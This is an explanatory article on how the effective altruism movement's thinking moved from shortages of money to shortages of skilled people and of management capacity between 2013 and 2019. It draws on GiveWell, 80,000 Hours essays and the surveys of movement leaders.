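# How effective altruism moved from "talent-constrained" to limits on absorbing people, 2015 to 2019

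## Effective altruism, 80,000 Hours and the early focus on donations

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, and then act on it. Many of them give to or work on global health, farmed animal welfare, or risks to humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours, a charity that started in Oxford, gives career advice to people in and around the movement. In 2015 it argued that effective altruism was more short of people than of money. By 2018 and 2019, the movement's small organisations were turning away many able applicants. 80,000 Hours moved towards describing the problem as a shortage of particular skills, and other writers argued that the organisations lacked the capacity to vet, train and manage newcomers.

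### Why the movement began with giving

The movement's first organisations advised donors. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in the United States, studies charities and recommends a few to the public. According to 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), it moved over $9.5 million to its top charities in 2012, and the amount was roughly doubling each year. In November 2009, two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise a sizeable share of their income to cost-effective charities. According to the society's *Our History*, 64 people joined within a year and pledged $21 million. That is about $330,000 each, so the figure must describe promises of future income rather than money already given.

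MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 because they could find no careers advice on which jobs do the most good. According to its website, the organisation grew out of a lecture in February 2011, after which several listeners changed their career plans and several asked the two speakers to set up an organisation. It was first called High Impact Careers, and its current name refers to the number of hours in a typical career (40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week). The charity publishes guides and advises people one to one. It ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability (how far extra effort would reduce them) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into them), and urges readers to look for work that addresses a high-ranking problem and suits their abilities.

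Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to register as a single charity so that they could pay staff, and in December 2011 the people running them voted to call the umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), MacAskill recalled that most of the terms then in use referred only to charity. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer and prominent donor in the movement, gave "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy" as examples in *Giving vs Doing* (2015). The Oxford group chose "altruism" partly to avoid restricting the name to charity. Even so, when the philosopher Peter Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism in March 2013, he spoke about the obligation to give, giving well, and earning more to give more.

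Kaufman thought it was easier to build a movement on donations than on careers. Anyone can use the same charity recommendation, while the best job for a person depends on their tastes and abilities. GiveWell could also draw on decades of work by economists, whereas research into altruistic careers had barely started. Donors can check on each other, since 10% of income is more than 5%, and they can give more or less without moving city. They also have something in common to talk about, which people in different professions soon lose. The year before, Karnofsky (2014) had similarly observed in *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* that one donor's dollar is worth about as much to a charity as another's, while human abilities are highly specialised, so general advice is harder to give about careers.

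### Earning to give, direct work and how to compare them

The best-known idea of the early movement was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Kaufman (2012), in *History of "Earning to Give"*, found no statement of it older than a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik. 80,000 Hours promoted it heavily in its first years, and the 2015 *EA Handbook* still included MacAskill's article *To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity*. Kaufman himself is the standard example. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes him as a Google engineer who earns $250,000 a year and gives away half, enough to pay nearly two non-profit chief executives at $65,000 each. 80,000 Hours cautions that this calculation does not prove he did more good than he could have done at a charity, because there may have been no good chief executive in need of the money.

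Direct work means working on a problem oneself, in research, policy, operations or management. Kaufman left Google for direct work in 2022, joining a project that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics.

To choose between the two, the movement's advisers asked about replaceability, meaning who would have done a job, and how well, if a given person had not taken it. If a charity has two excellent candidates for one post, the person it hires contributes only the difference between them, however valuable the work. But a trader who gives away half her pay has probably replaced someone who would have given little, so nearly all of her donation counts as extra. The comparison favours the charity job instead if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Much of the later dispute over a shortage of people was therefore about what happens to a job when a particular applicant does not take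 it.

Advisers also reasoned at the margin, asking what the next dollar or worker would add rather than what the average one had achieved. If every household in a district already has bed nets, another net does nothing there, even though the earlier ones saved lives. Marginal advice depends on what other people are already doing. Kaufman welcomed the movement's turn towards direct work in 2015 but said he was not telling people to stop donating. He thought someone undecided between the two should lean further towards direct work than before.

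An organisation or cause is funding-constrained if lack of money is the main thing holding it back. It is talent-constrained, or has a talent gap, if it would gain much more from a suitable extra worker than from extra money equal to that worker's salary. The glossary Effective Altruism Concepts gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. The first, which has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, is more talent-constrained than the second, which has less than $1 million and cannot afford to hire the good people who have applied.

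Karnofsky was using both words by 2014 and did not treat them as opposites. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he said that the causes he rated highest had too few people working on them because they had too little money, so jobs in them would be hard to get. Climate change and energy had the money, and jobs there were probably easier to find.

The glossary's example also leaves out a possible third organisation with enough money and suitable applicants but no manager free to train them.

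### Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and a small AI safety field

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became GiveWell's partner in 2011 and granted $2 million to GiveWell's recommended charities at the end of 2012. In 2014 the partners gave the name Open Philanthropy Project to their joint search for other causes worth funding. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In texts from the 2010s it appears as Open Philanthropy or "Open Phil".

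If a funder of that size is ready to pay for any project that meets its standard, an individual's $1,000 gift to such a project mostly saves the funder $1,000.

AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, was a tiny field between 2013 and 2015. A few institutes did most of the work that effective altruists followed, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, another young organization. Todd reported in his 2015 essay for 80,000 Hours, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, that Open Philanthropy added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. On that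 estimate, at most $11 million paid for every proposal the funders rated highly, not much more than GiveWell had moved to charities in 2012.

### Why GiveWell could not simply buy capacity

By 2013 GiveWell had the money to hire more staff and was trying to, but still had too few. Karnofsky's *We can't (simply) buy capacity*, published by GiveWell that August, gave this as the reason it did not research more charities or do more outreach, which people often asked him about. In his experience, a new employee took up existing staff's time at first and made up for it later, if at all. The people asking imagined that an organisation could quickly turn money into working hours, and that a bad hire would do it little harm.

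Taking on new researchers mainly used up senior people's time. A new researcher saved them time only if the research was reliable enough to use, and GiveWell had run into significant problems when it used employees' work without checking it. So managers trained recruits intensively, examined their early work closely and kept revising their view of what each person could handle alone. When that view went out of date, senior staff had to spend more hours finding out what had gone wrong.

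Vetting, or judging whether a person or project is good enough to hire or fund, was also hard. GiveWell had found that CVs and interviews of an hour or two predicted performance very poorly. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline, and some apparent stars had been a bad fit. It came to prefer referrals from people it trusted and trial periods on real work, both of which could take a lot of staff time.

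GiveWell also had few suitable first assignments for new staff. A useful one had to matter to GiveWell, require little experience of the job and come with a clear standard for judging the result. Senior staff usually had to do a new kind of research themselves, sometimes after many false starts, before they could teach it or tell whether someone else had done it well. Hiring therefore could not spare them this initial work.

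GiveWell's hiring could take six to twelve months or more from the start of a search to a new employee's first day, and a starting analyst's tasks in 2013 were very different from those of a year earlier. GiveWell was therefore betting that someone who suited its current work would also suit the next year's. If they didn't, it felt obliged to explain the problem, try to find them a better role and give them enough notice to find another job, especially if they had quit a job or moved to join.

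Karnofsky still thought that hiring was among the most worthwhile things GiveWell did. Some hires and trials had not been worth the management time they took, but the successful ones had been worth it many times over, and some analysts had gone on to recruit and manage others. He also accepted that money could buy certain kinds of help. GiveWell had contracted out its bookkeeping and simple web development with far less trouble, because it could define the task and recognise relevant experience on a CV. It could do neither for research or public communication, and it had looked into outsourcing management and recruiting and decided against it. Because GiveWell had to plan recruitment years ahead, a gift it could count on for several years was far more valuable than one that might never recur.

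One reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether higher salaries would solve the problem. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell was open to paying more and that he did not believe pay had held it back, though he could not say for sure. An environmental consultant wrote that keeping people was the harder task, because young research assistants left for graduate school after a few years and the employer lost its investment in training them.

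All this is one manager's testimony. Karnofsky gave little evidence because he could not discuss individual employees in public. He suggested that doubters ask people they knew at start-ups. The chief executive of another research institution with a similar budget commented, though, that all of it rang true.

By the definition above, GiveWell was talent-constrained in 2013, since it had money and wanted staff. But much of Karnofsky's explanation concerns the limited time of existing staff. A hundred more good applicants would have meant more people for the same few managers to assess. Karnofsky also wanted better candidates, so a shortage of suitable people was part of the problem, but his account does not show how large a part.

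Karnofsky put more weight on that part in the conference call on careers, where he described GiveWell as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor". Todd quoted the remark in 2015 and dated it to 2013, but the call took place on 23 January 2014, according to the summary Karnofsky published. Karnofsky told the callers that much of the bottleneck was finding people who knew their subject and could get things done, and that "it can't all be bought linearly". He acknowledged that the situation might be temporary. He wanted members to spread out into many fields and become good at things the movement could not yet do. This advice was about acquiring knowledge and had little to do with how many recruits a manager can train.

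### The vocabulary of the time

"Absorption-constrained" is a later label for an organisation or field that cannot put more suitable people to work because it is short of management, training, vetting or trust. Writers in the 2010s used several phrases for parts of this problem. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 of "capacity" and "capacity for capacity building". Todd's main term in 2015 was "talent gap", but he also wrote that the movement needed to "absorb new direct workers" and that "organisational capacity" takes time to build. The EA Forum's later topic page, *Constraints on effective altruism*, lists vetting and the ability to coordinate as scarce resources, alongside talent and funding, and refers readers to another topic, "scalably using labour".

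The word "absorb" also applies to money. Todd's essay mentions a bed-net charity that can absorb millions of dollars. *The Absorption Problem*, a later post on the same forum, is about whether charities could make good use of a sudden large rise in donations.

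## The 2015 argument that people were scarcer than money

Benjamin Todd's essay on talent gaps appeared on the 80,000 Hours website on 27 November 2015. He thought that many effective altruists saw doing good mainly as moving money to charities that were short of it, and he called this one of the movement's more serious mistakes. In his view, it led them to overemphasize earning to give and fundraising, neglect the skills that direct work requires, and overlook problems that donations do little to solve.

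He addressed the essay only to people who believed they could do substantially more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest. GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such transfers, could use enormous sums, so anyone who thinks no other option does more good should treat money as the main shortage.

### The definition as an inequality

Todd compared an extra worker with extra money equal to the salary, as in the definition above, but he did so for one kind of ability, X, at a time. In symbols, let MP_X be the progress that one more paid worker with X adds in a year, MP_F the progress that one more dollar adds, and w the salary. The cause is talent-constrained in X if

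MP_X ≫ w × MP_F

The following numbers are invented. A researcher at a small institute earns $80,000 and adds 12 units of progress a year. If a donor gave the institute another $80,000 instead, it would spend the money on computers, travel and a conference, which would add 3 units. The researcher adds four times as much as the money, so the institute has a talent gap for researchers. An animal charity has a dozen capable volunteers who want paid posts at $40,000. One more organiser would add 5 units a year, but another $40,000 would let the charity hire one of its volunteers, which would also add 5 units, so the charity has no talent gap, however useful its organisers are.

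Todd restated the definition for economists in terms of elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. He called a cause talent-constrained when output responds much more to talent X than to the funding needed to hire that talent at market rates. If the cause employs L such workers at wage w, their wage bill is wL. With total output Y, the elasticity is MP_X × L / Y for the workers and MP_F × wL / Y for the funding. Dividing the first by the second gives MP_X / (w × MP_F), so this definition matches the original as long as "funding" means the wage bill for X and not the whole budget.

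An organisation that could hire freely at the going salary would close such a gap by moving money from travel and computers into salaries until another researcher added no more than the same money spent elsewhere. A lasting gap therefore means that something is preventing an organisation from hiring. The gap looks the same whether suitable people do not exist, nobody can identify them, or no manager has time to train them. Todd himself said that money works slowly and with difficulty in talent-constrained causes. An employer might have to pay unusually high salaries, or wait a long time for new people to learn the right skills.

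### The case, cause by cause

The movement had begun by asking how to spend money well, and Todd thought its members had found funding gaps because they had looked for them. He asked which causes the movement would have chosen if its founders had instead looked for the best job for a talented young person. He suggested that a philanthropist can hardly buy better relations between the United States and China, but a young person could work on them by joining the foreign service. Civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars, so a slightly more capable one might do a great deal of good. The best scientists can usually get academic posts already, and they are far more productive than the median. He offered these as promising areas that the movement had barely examined.

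This explains why effective altruists might have overestimated the need for money. To show that people were scarcer than money, Todd went through the causes the movement already supported.

In international development, he wrote, anyone who could set up another charity that met GiveWell's criteria would gain access to tens of millions of dollars. GiveWell had also told him or the public that logistical problems on the ground were usually more pressing than funding, though cash transfers could still absorb a lot of money. Most of the organisations that built the effective altruism movement or researched its priorities reported more trouble hiring than fundraising. There were few organisations campaigning for freer migration that a donor could support, but Open Philanthropy was looking for some. In biomedical research, 80,000 Hours had asked four professors how much annual funding they would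 trade for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

Factory farming was the main exception. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, told Todd that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to hire them. Even there, Todd thought potential leaders and innovators were scarce. He also thought people could be scarcer than money if meat substitutes were the best approach, because companies and universities could develop those without donations.

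Most of this evidence is what leaders and experts told Todd or his colleagues, and the examples involve rather different kinds of people. International development needed someone who could found and run an exceptional charity. The professors estimated the monetary value of a star because the question specified one. None of the examples shows that an able graduate without those abilities would have been worth more to a cause than a donation.

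### AI safety and the problem of trust

Todd cited several recent grants in AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had raised large academic grants for safety research, but he wrote that they might not find enough talented researchers to fill all the posts. He also cited Musk's $10 million and the $1 million that Open Philanthropy meant to spend on the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think there was enough talent.

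Todd did not expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. Some funders worried instead that nobody could make progress on the problem at all, so their priority was for someone to demonstrate that progress was possible. Todd wrote that earlier attempts to do so had brought large increases in funding.

The Open Philanthropy grant is weaker evidence for a shortage of people than it appears in this account. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* gives the amount as $1,186,000 and explains that the good proposals would cost more than the available funding. The first round was due to distribute about $6 million of Musk's gift, so roughly $7 million in total covered the proposals the funders rated highly. Before Open Philanthropy contributed, competent researchers were waiting for money. This funding shortage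 ended within a single grant round, which does fit Todd's wider point that funding gaps are easier to close.

In a footnote, Todd gave a more general reason to expect talent gaps and described it as especially uncertain. It relies on principal-agent problems, which arise when someone pays another person to act for them but cannot easily check the work and does not share that person's aims. Suppose a funder pays computer scientists who do not care about existential risk to study the dangers of artificial intelligence. The questions are vague, so the funder can hardly tell from day to day whether the research is going well, and the researchers may struggle even to guess which work the funder would value. Todd concluded that in practice only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, however talented the others are.

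Once a funder runs out of people it trusts, it can abandon work that is hard to monitor or pay far more to keep everyone's incentives aligned. Either way, each dollar buys less progress. Bed nets and cash transfers largely avoid this problem because donors can see whether they arrive.

On this argument, a worker is scarce largely because a funder already trusts them. A newcomer with the skills and the right motives may still be of little use to a funder who cannot verify those motives, and verifying them takes time from people the funder does trust. The footnote therefore describes a limit on absorbing people as well as a shortage of talent, although Todd concluded only that talent was short.

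### Forecasts of money and the time it takes to build teams

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, because many of them had only just started work and could expect very high incomes. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. It was then granting several tens of millions of dollars a year and seemed to be planning for hundreds of millions.

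He also estimated how fast Open Philanthropy would have to spend. A 5% return on $8 billion is $400 million a year, and giving away the capital over 40 years adds another $200 million. The $600 million total is a little high, because returns shrink as the capital does. A constant annual payment that emptied the fund after 40 years would be about $466 million, which is still consistent with his conclusion that Open Philanthropy needed to spend well over $400 million a year.

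Todd knew of nothing that would increase direct work at a similar rate. People already doing it would gain experience and learn to use larger budgets, but he doubted that this could produce tenfold growth within a few years. To keep the balance from shifting, the movement would have to take in new direct workers much faster than new funders. He thought this would be slow because organisations had to involve newcomers, make sure they had the relevant skills and "come to trust them enough to fund them". Building organisational capacity also took time.

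Todd saw these delays as a reason to expect talent to stay scarce. But they would also limit the effect of many more people following his advice, because an institute that needs two years to train and trust a recruit would still need two years if it received a hundred applications.

His longer-term case, which he called speculative, was that movement organisations had a good record of raising outside money, for instance from Good Ventures and the investor Peter Thiel. He found it easier to raise this money than to hire many people who lacked an effective altruist outlook. Members also tended to have high earning potential, particularly in finance and technology. And because money can move to any cause, donors can fill a funding gap soon after someone finds it, but assembling a trusted team takes years. In August 2021, 80,000 Hours added a link to an update on how the balance between funding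 and people had changed.

### What the definition leaves out

In Todd's definition, the worker is already in the job, so the inequality does not include the cost of finding, training and supervising that person. That cost had been Karnofsky's main concern at GiveWell.

Adding those costs to the invented institute changes the result. Suppose a senior researcher there works 1,500 hours a year and produces 30 units of progress, or 0.02 units an hour. Finding the new researcher and supervising their first year takes 500 of those hours, and each later year of supervision takes 100.

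| | Researcher's output | Cost in senior time | Net gain | Gain from $80,000 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 22 | 9 |

Hiring is still much better if the researcher stays three years, but the institute would have done better with the money if the researcher leaves after one. Its director could truthfully say that each experienced researcher is worth four times their salary and still have good reason not to recruit this year. Todd suggested measuring talent gaps by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. Their answers depend on whether they subtract these costs. The same problem recurred in the surveys 80,000 Hours later ran.

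Todd recognised that managers were scarce. His list of the movement's needs included people who could manage a team and get things done, as well as managers and operations staff for AI safety institutes. He treated management as one talent gap among several, which fits his definition, since another good manager might be worth many times their pay. But talent gaps affect each other. Another researcher adds less to an organisation that is short of managers, and the organisation may have to fill that gap before it can use recruits for other roles.

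Like Kaufman, he acknowledged that it was easier to build a movement around donations, since any given talent gap suits only a fraction of people, and he thought the movement had been right to start with them. He also conceded that the effect of adding a particular person is harder to measure than the effect of adding money, because a charity that has tested a programme with one sum can be fairly confident about what a larger sum will do. He granted, too, that someone who is "30% altruistic" can give away 30% of their income but can rarely devote 30% of a working week to a cause.

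These concessions did not change his conclusion that more of the movement's most enthusiastic members should turn to talent gaps. But they come late in a long essay, much of which discusses whether causes, and the community as a whole, are more "talent constrained" than "funding constrained". A reader could easily overlook the X in the definition and conclude that the movement was short of talented people in general. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning to the top of the page, saying that the term had caused confusion.

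### Why organisations did not simply pay more

About 20 months before Todd's essay, Vipul Naik (2014) had raised the objection, in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, that an organisation willing to give up a great deal of money to get a particular kind of worker could offer that money to the worker. He called an organisation talent-constrained if it would rather have one superstar than enough extra money to hire several people at its current salaries. He then considered five explanations for why such organisations did not bid up pay for talent.

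1. The organisation has no spare cash, so its willingness to forgo a hypothetical donation does not let it pay anyone more. Naik thought this common among small organisations but did not think "talent-constrained" was the right word for it.
2. The talented people barely exist. Naik was not convinced, because superstars may never apply to an organisation that is known for modest pay.
3. The right people would accept low pay because they believe in the work, so a demand for a high salary counts against a candidate. He thought this might hold for effective altruist organisations.
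4. Large differences in pay damage morale, or force the employer to raise everyone's salary.
5. Employers or their funders have an irrational dislike of high salaries.

People who had done the hiring replied in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranked workplace equality first, irrational funders second and a real lack of talent third, saying he spoke from experience. MIRI's chief executive, who posted as lukeprog, agreed with the order. He admitted he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries and that, in retrospect, the board had been right to overrule him in two cases. He now worried that effective altruist donors preferred "martyr-ish salaries".

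He also said that good candidates were hard to recognise. He had joined MIRI with no executive experience and no relevant technical background. Nate Soares, a researcher, had no publications and had learned logic and model theory only a few months before MIRI hired him. Both had turned out well, and there were probably other good hires MIRI would not know how to recognise. Another commenter, gwern, described the general problem as a shortage of "reliably diagnosable" talented people. Offering more money can attract more candidates, but it doesn't help an employer tell which of them are good, and it may even attract more people who only look good.

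One way round this is to pay people well only after they have proved themselves. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the movement, pointed out that banks, consultancies and law firms already do so. They hire many juniors and promote some to very high salaries, while the rest leave. But this requires enough senior staff to supervise and judge the juniors, and enough money to employ many who will leave.

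Todd replied to the salary objection in a short aside. He wrote that labour and capital are imperfect substitutes and that labour comes in many types, so output can respond differently to each. This explains why an institute cannot replace a mathematician with more computers, but not why it cannot use the money to hire another mathematician. Todd needed his claim about AI safety to explain that: higher pay would attract few suitable people because the training took years and hardly anyone was interested. That claim is about the next few years, and it is less convincing over a period long enough for people to retrain.

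In 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explained more fully why organisations don't simply raise salaries. In its example, an organisation has ten staff, each paid $50,000, and offers 10% more to attract an eleventh. If it gives everyone the same rise for fairness, its payroll goes from $500,000 to $605,000, so the eleventh person costs $105,000, about twice the old salary. 80,000 Hours added that some potential employees care little about money, that high pay can attract people with the wrong motives, and that higher salaries don't shorten a long search or training process. It still advised organisations to seriously consider paying more for hard-to-fill roles.

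The arithmetic explains a moderate talent gap. A hire worth one and a half times the old salary may not justify the rise, but one worth four times the old salary clearly does. If it took a 50% rise to attract the eleventh person, that person would cost six and a half times the old salary, and many more gaps would be too expensive to close. Whether raising pay is a worthwhile way to close a gap therefore depends on how strongly applicants respond to pay, which neither Todd nor 80,000 Hours estimated.

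A later essay, *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, restated the objection, arguing that the custom of paying well below market rates reduces the supply of workers and makes talent constraints worse. It also quoted Karnofsky's observation that some people require much more pay than others even when they strongly support the mission. If he was right, those people's salary demands are poor evidence of their commitment, and Naik's third explanation fails for them.

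### How many people should earn to give

Todd's essay was also part of an argument that had begun that summer about how many people should earn to give. In July 2015, MacAskill wanted to correct the impression that his organisation mainly promoted earning to give. He and three colleagues each estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers, which he presented as a straw poll, were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20% (80,000 Hours, 2015). MacAskill explained that effective altruist organisations generally reported needing talent more than money, that one successful donor could pay several salaries, and that Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over 30 to 40 years. He acknowledged that the shortage of talent might be temporary, because new activities in small fields such as AI safety could absorb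 much more funding.

Wildeford (2015), who then used the name Hurford, argued in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* that about 50% of the movement, and perhaps as much as 80%, should earn to give. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. In one survey, people earning to give donated an average of $9,500 a year. At that rate, it would take 263 donors to provide the $2.5 million for each employee, which would mean that 99.6% of people should earn to give.

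At the other extreme, he took the lowest estimate for GiveDirectly, which was room for $40,000 in donations per employee, and the $56,000 a year that donors hoped to be giving within three years. He arrived at 29%, but the figure should have been about 42%, because his own ratio was one donor for every 1.4 workers. He gave more weight to a simpler calculation, in which an employee costs $50,000 a year and a typical donor gives $50,000, so the movement needs one donor for each worker.

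A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that Wildeford had picked two of the charities best able to use money, so their need for donors was no surprise. The staff member added that the donation surveys covered people at the start of their careers, some still at college, and that Wildeford was comparing the malaria charity's exceptional founder with an average donor. In November, Todd repeated the objection to Wildeford's choice of charities. He argued that GiveWell recommends the malaria charity because it needs money far more than staff, and that someone who started from GiveWell itself or the Future of Humanity Institute would reach the opposite conclusion.

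Part of the disagreement arose because 80,000 Hours had asked about talented graduates willing to take any job, while Wildeford was writing about everyone in the movement, a difference he acknowledged. Another commenter preferred 25% to 50%, because many members would go into politics, academia or journalism, where they would neither donate large sums nor need a salary from the movement.

A recruiter for MIRI objected to the division between funding and talent. The recruiter asked whether an institute that offers $50,000 for a world-class researcher and finds nobody is short of talent or of money. MIRI had more trouble finding mathematicians than raising funds. But with reliable funding it could have run seminars at universities, hired technically skilled recruiters and started a programme to bring researchers on, which would have made mathematicians easier to find. The staff member from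 80,000 Hours agreed that many causes were short of both.

A year later, MacAskill (2016) worried in *Should you switch away from earning to give* that the movement would overcorrect. He still thought 15% was about the right share of people to earn to give, but wanted them to be those with the greatest comparative advantage in earning. In his example, Jane could donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, and Joe could donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane would donate more, but each of her papers would cost $12,500 in lost donations and each of Joe's nearly $16,700, so Jane should do the research and Joe should earn.

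MacAskill also noted that many organisations paid well below market rates and could use more money to attract experienced staff. One commenter dismissed the 15% as the average of four employees' unsupported guesses. MacAskill reported that only 10% of attendees at the movement's main conference that year planned to earn to give in the long term. In an informal survey there, organisations said they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. He said he would not be very surprised if the movement were stressing its need for funds again within a few years.

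## The surveys that put a dollar value on staff, 2016 to 2019

Todd had suggested measuring talent gaps by asking leaders how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours asked the movement's organisations versions of that question in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The median answer for a senior employee was $1 million or more in both 2017 and 2018, and 80,000 Hours said that people discussed such figures widely and largely accepted them. But the wording changed each year, and the surveys never asked what an organisation expected to gain from its next recruit.

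### Three versions of the question

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations, and it published the answers in March 2017 in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* It asked each organisation how much in donations would make it indifferent between hiring and not hiring its most recent recruit. Twelve organisations answered this question. Their median answer was $307,000, and a few very high answers raised the mean to $505,000. 80,000 Hours concluded that someone as able as these recruits should earn to give if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would otherwise spend in the job.

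The question did not say whether the donation would come once or every year. In a correction dated 27 March 2017, 80,000 Hours allowed for both readings by giving ranges for the yearly value, with a median between $77,000 and $307,000 and a mean between $126,000 and $505,000. The low ends came from dividing the answers by four, because a single payment had to cover the person's whole stay, which the charity put at four years. Kaufman's $125,000 a year from his Google salary would have exceeded the low end of the median range.

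The next results appeared in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). In August 2017, 38 people from 17 organisations completed the survey, most of them at the EA Leaders Forum, an annual invitation-only meeting, held that year in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours now asked separately about a typical recent senior hire and a typical recent junior hire. Respondents said how much money would have made up for the person not being available "for you or anyone to hire for a further 3 years". The median was $1.0 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. The senior mean was $7.6 million, which fell to $3.6 million when 80,000 Hours left out one answer. About two dozen people answered the senior question, so the omitted answer must have been close to $100 million.

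In June 2018 the charity surveyed 37 people, again mostly at the forum, and published the answers that October in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). It now asked how much compensation would just make up for a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The median rose to $3.0 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire named $10 million or more.

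| | August 2016 | August 2017 | June 2018 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 16 organisations | 38 people | 37 people | 33 people |
| Senior hire, median | $307,000 (last hire, any level) | $1.0m | $3.0m | none reported |
| Senior hire, mean | $505,000 (last hire, any level) | $7.6m | $7.4m | none reported |
| Junior hire, median | | $250,000 | $450,000 | none reported |
| Junior hire, mean | | $1.2m | $1.05m | none reported |
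| Short of talent | 2.1 on a single scale from 1 (talent) to 5 (funding) | 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 4 | 2.8 on a scale of 0 to 4 | little change, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Short of funding | (same scale) | 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 4 | 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 4 | little change, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The senior median tripled between 2017 and 2018, but the means changed little, and 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar. It also restated the 2017 means slightly higher, at $8.2 million and $1.3 million. The rise in the median is poor evidence that staff had become scarcer, because both the sample and the question had changed. In 2017 respondents imagined a good recruit arriving three years late, while in 2018 they imagined losing a current colleague, perhaps in the middle of several projects. The senior roles they had in mind included founders, chief executives, and directors of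 operations and research, and a small organisation that loses its founder may lose much more than one worker's output.

### Cross-checks on the dollar figures

The ratings in the table also pointed to a shortage of people, though less strongly. The 2016 scale ran from talent-constrained to funding-constrained, so an organisation short of both could only place itself in the middle. From 2017, respondents rated the two shortages separately. In 2018, many organisations reported that neither held them back much, and 80,000 Hours suggested that they might already be the right size or lack something else, such as insights or "management capacity".

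In 2016, 80,000 Hours had also asked how managers spent their time. On average they spent 12% on fundraising and 9% on hiring, which is odd for organisations that said they were mainly short of people. It thought managers might believe the right candidates did not exist, might be putting too little effort into hiring, or might be spending the time on keeping existing staff.

The 2017 survey asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28% and 40%. These answers can be used to check the dollar values put on staff. For example, an imaginary organisation with ten staff and a budget of $1 million a year would need $3 million to double its funding for three years. That would add 28% to its work, so $1 million would buy a little over 9%, or rather more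 if the first dollars do the most good. A leader who valued a senior colleague at $1 million would therefore be crediting one of the ten staff with about a tenth of the work, while a value of $10 million would imply that the colleague mattered over three times as much as a doubled budget.

Respondents in 2018 were also less willing to wait for staff than for donations. They said how long they would have waited to get two people as good as their last hire, instead of getting just that one when they did. The median answer was two years, which implies that they discounted future staff by 41% a year, compared with 16% for donations. 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about this question, partly because some organisations had no use for a second person with the same skills.

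Eighteen respondents also estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add certain kinds of people to the community. The median estimate was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, and $1.43 million for someone able to join an AI strategy team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute. The answers depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have pictured grants it would make that year in the same field, while others may have pictured its last dollar, which might go to global health decades later.

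### The skills that leaders wanted

The most consistent results were about particular skills. In 2016 the charity counted how many organisations wanted to hire for each role. In the next two surveys it counted how many people named each skill, first as one their own organisation would need and then as one the whole community would need. In 2018 each person could name up to six skills. A generalist researcher can investigate many kinds of question, and operations staff run hiring, offices and budgets.

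| Skill | Own organisation: 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Whole community: 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist research | 10 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Management | 7 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Operations | 6 | 10 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| Judging what matters most (reworded in 2018) | | 20 | 10 | 21 | 15 |
| Government and policy | | 6 | 7 | 23 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Web development | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
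| Great enthusiasm for effective altruism | | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
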